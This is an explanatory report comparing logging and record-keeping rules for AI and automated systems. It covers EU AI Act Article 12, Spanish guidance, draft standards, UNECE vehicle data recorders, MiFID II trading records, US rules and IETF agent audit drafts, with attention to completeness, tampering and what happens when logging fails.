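A general-purpose agent can easily become a high-risk system, for example if the shop tells its agent to rank job applicants. Under the Act, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the duties of its *provider*, normally the party that developed the system or sells it under its own name. The shop would then be both provider and deployer, and would be responsible for logging functions that the agent's developer may never have built.

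Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which contains the logging rules, applies to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027 and to Annex I products from August 2, 2028. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, but EU lawmakers postponed both in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. A system already on the market by the new date for its category generally has to comply only if someone significantly changes its design, so some older systems may run without such logs for years.

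### What Article 12 requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose.

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains these rules in a non-binding guide with invented examples. One is a system that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its log contains the time, type and amount of each dose, the blood glucose level before and after, any alerts about dangerous patterns, and changes to the prescription.

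Such a log could serve all three of Article 12's purposes. It must help identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it. Repeated low readings after normal doses would be a warning of such danger. The log must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after sale. By comparing many patients, the manufacturer might find that low readings became more common after a software update. Finally, the log must help deployers monitor the system in use, so a hospital should be able to notice when a patient is in trouble.

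Deployers who find reason to think that the system presents such a risk must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Findings from the log therefore lead to a defined response, as safety engineers expect of a control. But Article 12 sets no deadline for reading the log. A hospital could satisfy the article by reviewing it once a month, which would be far too late for a patient with dangerously low blood sugar.

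The article lists four things that logs must contain at a minimum, but only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database.

| Required information | What an investigator can learn | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | When the system was running | Who ordered the search, and why |
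| Reference database | Which collection of faces it searched | The database's contents on that day |
| Input data that led to a match | Which image produced the match | Images that produced no match |
| People who verified the result | Who confirmed the match | What they looked at first |

The third row means that nobody can measure missed matches from a minimal log. If a camera fails to recognize a missing child, the log need not include the image. There is a good reason for this, since keeping every passerby's face would seriously intrude on privacy. The fourth row reflects a separate rule that at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

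AESIA would add the system's confidence in each match, the camera and location, and any software updates, which would help an investigator work out whether a false match came from a poor image or a recent update. The agency's example, a system that recognizes employees as they arrive at work, is less well chosen, because people who knowingly present themselves at a terminal are taking part in their own identification.

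### How long to keep the logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular may require them to delete some details sooner. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control. If the insulin system stores its log at the hospital, the hospital must keep it, and the manufacturer must obtain the data it needs for its own monitoring.

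Six months is short compared with the time some incidents, such as Anthropic's in January 2026, take to surface. A rejected job applicant may also need longer to discover a pattern of discrimination and find a lawyer. The phrase about the system's purpose could justify keeping the logs longer in both cases, but the operator decides first, and a court or authority would probably review that decision only after the logs were gone.

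On a reasoned request, an authority can demand the logs from a provider. Failing to keep them can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover; for a large company, the higher amount applies. This gives operators a reason to keep a log even if it could later be used against them.

### What the text leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record "relevant" events, but it sets no acceptable rate of loss and no method for finding missing entries. If a recruitment system rejects 1,000 applicants and logs only 990 of the rejections, the ten unlogged applicants might be a random sample or the ten with the strongest discrimination claims.

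Article 12 also doesn't mention tampering. The Act's cybersecurity rules require high-risk systems to resist unauthorized outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and a careful provider would extend this protection to the log. But an employer that edited its own log after a complaint would not be an unauthorized outsider. Other laws may punish the employer for destroying evidence, but Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, an outside anchor or anything else that would reveal the change.

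Article 12 also leaves the provider to decide how a system responds when logging fails. The words "technically allow" describe an ability, which a provider could argue a system still has when its disk is full. A court might answer that a system which regularly loses its log doesn't allow for recording "over the lifetime". Even on that stricter reading, the article doesn't specify whether the system should stop, continue with a gap marker or switch to a backup.

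Some flexibility makes sense, because the same rule has to cover exam grading and insulin pumps. A grading system can stop until its full disk is replaced, but a pump that stopped whenever its memory filled up could kill someone. A general rule to fail closed, meaning to stop whenever logging fails, would therefore be worse than no rule.

Article 12's lack of detail on human supervision is harder to defend. Except for the biometric systems, it doesn't expressly require a record of who reviewed a decision or what they saw, and this omission is part of the interaction-trace gap.

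### How Spain's supervisor reads the rules

AESIA's guide goes well beyond the article. It lists 19 kinds of information that a record may contain, including the model's version and settings, the inputs and their source, the outputs, error rates, security events and links to other records. The guide recommends that the provider start from its risk assessment and decide, for each measure that reduces a risk, whether it needs a record as evidence, rather than record everything.

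For a system that recommends employees for promotion, one risk is discrimination, so the provider would log the candidates' profiles and scores, the evaluators' comments, the final decision and the reasons for it. A log designed mainly to find software faults could easily omit the decision and the reasons. The guide also recommends that providers repeat the assessment when circumstances change, because an event that seemed unimportant at launch may matter later.

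AESIA treats integrity as a basic principle and wants records to be accurate, complete and free from unauthorized changes. Operators should also protect them from loss, for example with redundant servers, and record who accessed them, from where and with what permissions. People who need to read the logs can use copies, which reduces the risk to the originals. Deletion needs authorization and documentation, and nobody may destroy records involved in a legal case until they are released.

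These are sensible precautions, but the guide doesn't explain how an outsider could check that a log is complete. In its example division of responsibilities, one system administrator keeps the recording systems running, ensures that their documentation is complete, and may also manage the storage. That arrangement could protect the log from the AI system but would do little against a dishonest administrator. AESIA does suggest making someone independent of the system's development and administration responsible for capturing records, which would help if that person also kept a copy.

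The guide mentions system failures as events to log but is silent on what the AI system should do when the logging itself fails.

### Whether technical standards fill the gaps

The EU expects technical standards to supply much of the detail the Act omits. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show compliance without that presumption.

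Two draft standards, EN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970, deal with logging. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, describes EN 18229-1 as the one intended to give this legal presumption. EN 18229-1 covers using risk management to choose which events to log, monitoring by providers and deployers, instructions for users, and the special rules for biometric identification. For technical help it refers to ISO/IEC 24970, which is entirely about AI system logging.

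Neither standard was finished at the start of 2026. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, ended on February 10, 2026, and the European catalogue entry listed a publication date of June 14, 2027. If that date holds, legal duties for providers of Annex III systems will start less than six months after publication, so a company that has to redesign its logging will probably need to start from the draft.

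The ISO/IEC draft makes risk the main criterion for deciding which events to detect, treat as relevant and log. Error entries should be detailed. According to VDE's summary, they include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, the notice to users and the steps to recovery. Such entries would record an agent's blocked or abandoned attempts, which a log of final results omits.

According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and which events are relevant may change. This is a good reason to keep logging adjustable. It also means that a log can follow the standard and still lack a field that investigators later need.

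On the three gaps in the Act, the draft provides a process more often than an answer:

| Question | What the draft requires or recommends | What the provider still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| How complete must the log be? | Choose events according to risk, and justify the criteria | Which events to leave out, and how many lost entries are acceptable |
| Must it resist tampering? | Identify the requirements for protecting integrity | Whether to use permissions, signatures or outside anchors |
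| What happens when logging fails? | Specify the handling of failures, such as a full log memory, in the documentation | Whether to stop, continue or limit the system |

The last row improves on Article 12 because someone has to decide in advance whether the system will continue without a log, and write that decision down. A provider who documented that its recruitment system would continue could still comply, but an authority could then ask for the reasons. That would be difficult if nobody had considered the question.

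VDE overstates the measures' effect when it writes that together they "guarantee" auditable and trustworthy records. Under the draft, an organization's own governance rules determine who may read, write or delete its logs, and an outsider would need further evidence to know whether anyone had misused those rights.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Vehicles have more detailed rules. The AI Act mostly leaves them to vehicle approval law, which relies heavily on regulations negotiated at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). These regulations require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records what the automated system did and who was in control.

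An older regulation, UN Regulation 157, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in cars that can keep their lane without the driver's supervision. The DSSAD records when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency maneuver. The stored data must survive a serious crash and be protected against manipulation. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first.

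Regulation 157 is also unusually clear about recorder failure: a driver can activate the automated system only if the DSSAD is working. This fits the earlier calculation for a parked vehicle, where not starting a trip did much less harm than stopping on a motorway. Because the rule concerns activation, it doesn't force a car to brake in traffic when its recorder fails.

On June 24, 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for systems that perform the whole driving task, including in vehicles without a steering wheel. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

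Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave the same estimate. But in a formal notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) still calls Regulation 185 a draft. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, it will become final and enter into force on the same day, which can't be before about January 30, 2027. Countries that object or announce a later start don't have to apply it when it enters into force.

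The adopted text consists of a main document, WP.29/2026/137, and a set of late changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, these include changes to the data recording specifications. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group has already requested permission to develop amendments to both sets of rules.

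### What the new recorder stores

The recorder keeps two kinds of data. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped records of events, such as the system switching on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or starting a fallback response. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, the recorder also stores a detailed series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the working group moved this guidance into an annex of the regulation, which turned its recommendations into rules.

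The detailed series includes images. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction from April, requires them from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. UNECE proposed the same interval for the global version in May.

Because a collision can happen at any time, a recorder that captures images from before the trigger must continuously store the latest seven seconds, overwriting older images as new ones arrive. When a trigger occurs, it saves the stored images and records for another seven seconds. At 108 kilometers per hour, the images from before the trigger cover 210 meters of road.

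That should usually be enough to show whether a pedestrian was visible and when the vehicle began to brake. It may be too short to explain why the vehicle entered a closed lane half a minute earlier, although the time-stamped events could help. The method also depends on the trigger, because the recorder overwrites the images within seconds if the system fails to detect that it has hit someone.

Investigators must be able to retrieve the data, whether it is stored in the vehicle or on a remote server. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, so that investigators don't depend on the manufacturer's proprietary software. If the vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show when the system was switched on and off. Data protection rules can limit access to the exact times.

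### The dispute over data volume

Car parts suppliers support the new rules but object to the amount of data required. In *Shaping the standard*, their European association, CLEPA, warns without giving figures that requiring non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and slow down compliance.

A rough calculation suggests that storing images around triggers is affordable. Suppose each of a vehicle's six cameras stores ten one-megabyte images per second. A 14-second recording would take up 840 megabytes, and a full hour 216 gigabytes. A hundred triggers a year would produce 84 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory card. Sending that much from every vehicle in a large fleet to remote storage would cost considerably more, and suppliers would also have to build a recorder that survives a crash. So the objection applies more to long retention in the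 cloud, or to a growing list of measurements, than to the 14 seconds.

Regulators want the data partly because ordinary crash recorders miss important accidents. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that these recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, which a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not be. The DSSAD is supposed to record such collisions, as well as occasions when the automated system fell back to a safer state.

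The record can also determine liability. In Great Britain, if the automated system was driving at the time of a crash, responsibility passes from the person in the vehicle to the company authorized to put the system on the road. A time-stamped record of whether the person or the system was in control would settle many cases.

A further reason is how authorities will approve these vehicles. According to the session report that accompanies the April correction, the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. Authorities therefore need data from real traffic to check that argument. Chen and Hynd point out that authorities can then compare what the system did with what the manufacturer said it would do. The fleet studies of human drivers are weak evidence that this will reduce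 accidents, because much of the benefit there probably came from coaching the drivers, whereas with automated vehicles somebody has to find the fault and correct the software.

Chen and Hynd worked on the list of data for the British transport ministry. With collision investigators, they separated essential items from merely useful ones, and they tested the list on invented accidents to see what each item would contribute. This is a reasonable way to answer the suppliers because it gives every item a purpose. But investigators had a strong say in what counted as essential, while the suppliers would bear much of the cost.

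The two sides reached at least a partial compromise. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists suppliers' and carmakers' comments on the recording interval on February 3, 2026, and an agreed text on intervals the next day. It also lists proposals from Japan and the European Commission for a second phase. Japan's proposal would add more data, so the two sides will probably argue about volume again.

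### Older duties in algorithmic trading

European financial firms that trade by computer have had to keep logs since January 2018, under a law called MiFID II and its technical standards. The strictest rules apply to firms that do high-frequency trading, in which programs send large numbers of orders at very high speed. These firms must record every order immediately after sending it, including a code for the person or algorithm that made the decision, and keep the record for five years. Their clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of universal time so that investigators can put orders from different firms in sequence.

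The most useful rule for ensuring that logs are complete requires all firms that use trading algorithms to reconcile their own logs with the information that exchanges, brokers and clearing houses hold about the firms' orders and risks. They must do this in real time where those parties supply the data in real time. Exchanges must also keep their own order records. If a firm omitted an order from its log, the log would therefore not match another party's records. The AI Act doesn't require this kind of outside evidence.

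For each material change to their trading software, firms must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. At Knight Capital, such a record might have described the new code correctly without revealing that the technician had missed the eighth server. The standard's other requirements would have been more useful there. Firms must apply limits to orders before sending them, have staff monitor trading in real time, and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about 850,000 dollars, a tiny part of the total.

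The rule on order records doesn't cover what a firm should do if its recorder fails. Firms record an order after they send it, so a crash between the two steps can leave an order in the market with no entry in the firm's log, although the exchange should still have a record of it. Firms must be able to cancel all their open orders at once and to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. A firm could use either measure when its recorder fails.

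This system is expensive, and it works partly because nearly every trade passes through a regulated exchange or another firm that keeps its own records. An agent that sends emails, edits files and browses the web has no such counterpart for most of its actions. Payments are the exception, because the shop can compare its log with the payment service's ledger every day.

### The position in the United States

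The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 12 that applies to AI agents in general. Their operators must follow whatever recording rules cover their industry. Hospitals, for example, must be able to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. An agent falls under that rule only because it reads patient files.

Securities brokers face one of the stricter rules on tampering. They must keep electronic records either on storage that nobody can rewrite or in a system that preserves a full history of changes, so that an examiner can recreate the original. They also need a redundant copy, or an equivalent way to reach the records if the main system becomes unavailable. They must keep most records for three or six years. An AI agent that placed orders or wrote to customers for a broker would produce records covered by this rule.

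Federal agencies follow NIST's catalogue of controls, in which AU-5 leaves the response to a logging failure largely to the organization.

For vehicles, the US road safety agency requested public comments on the global rules in January 2026. Its notice, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), explains that after an adoption, each country in the treaty should start the process of bringing some or all of the rules into its own law, and a country that concludes it can't do so sends a written explanation. The vote in June therefore didn't oblige American manufacturers to install a DSSAD. Canada is in the same treaty. According to a record of the January negotiations in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

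### Internet drafts on agent records

Engineers have also proposed common formats for agent records in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is one of these drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Until a working group adopts it, a draft represents only its authors' views, so a vendor that advertises "compliance" with one may be following a single person's proposal. Even a finished IETF standard is binding only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

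The drafts differ on what should happen when recording fails. Some require a record before a risky action, while one recommends that observe-only software let the agent continue.

A company can often follow both by using separate components. The shop's payment gateway could refuse an unrecorded refund, while a tool that collects performance data could fail without stopping anything. The conflict arises when one component does both jobs. If the gateway also collects the performance data, its developer has to decide which failures block a payment, and the customer couldn't tell which ones do from a general label of "fail-open" or "fail-closed".

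A shared format would be useful even without a shared rule on failure. Investigators could read records from several vendors with the same tools, and one company's agent could pass an approval number to another company's agent in a field that both can read.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who must record | What | How long | Protection | When recording fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers build the logging function; providers and deployers keep the logs they control | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | No specific rule in Article 12 | No rule in Article 12 |
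| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturers equip the vehicle | Changes of control and emergency maneuvers | Oldest entries overwritten first | Resistant to crashes and manipulation | The driver can't activate the automated system |
| EU high-frequency trading | Trading firms, with separate records at exchanges | Every order | Five years | Comparison with outside records | No specific rule for the order record |
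| US securities brokers | Brokers | Orders, messages and other business records | Mostly three or six years | Unalterable storage or a full history of changes | Redundant copy or equivalent |
| IETF drafts on agents | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Agents' actions and decisions | Depends on the draft | Hash chain in Sharif's draft | The drafts disagree |

Several laws can apply to the same log. Suppose a European bank uses an agent to assess loan applications, which is an Annex III use. The AI Act requires banks to keep such logs with the documentation they hold under financial services law, which can mean keeping them for years instead of six months. Data protection law still requires the bank to delete personal details it no longer needs. The bank would have to decide field by field what to keep and use a log format that lets it erase an applicant's address without breaking the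 chain that protects the record of the decision.
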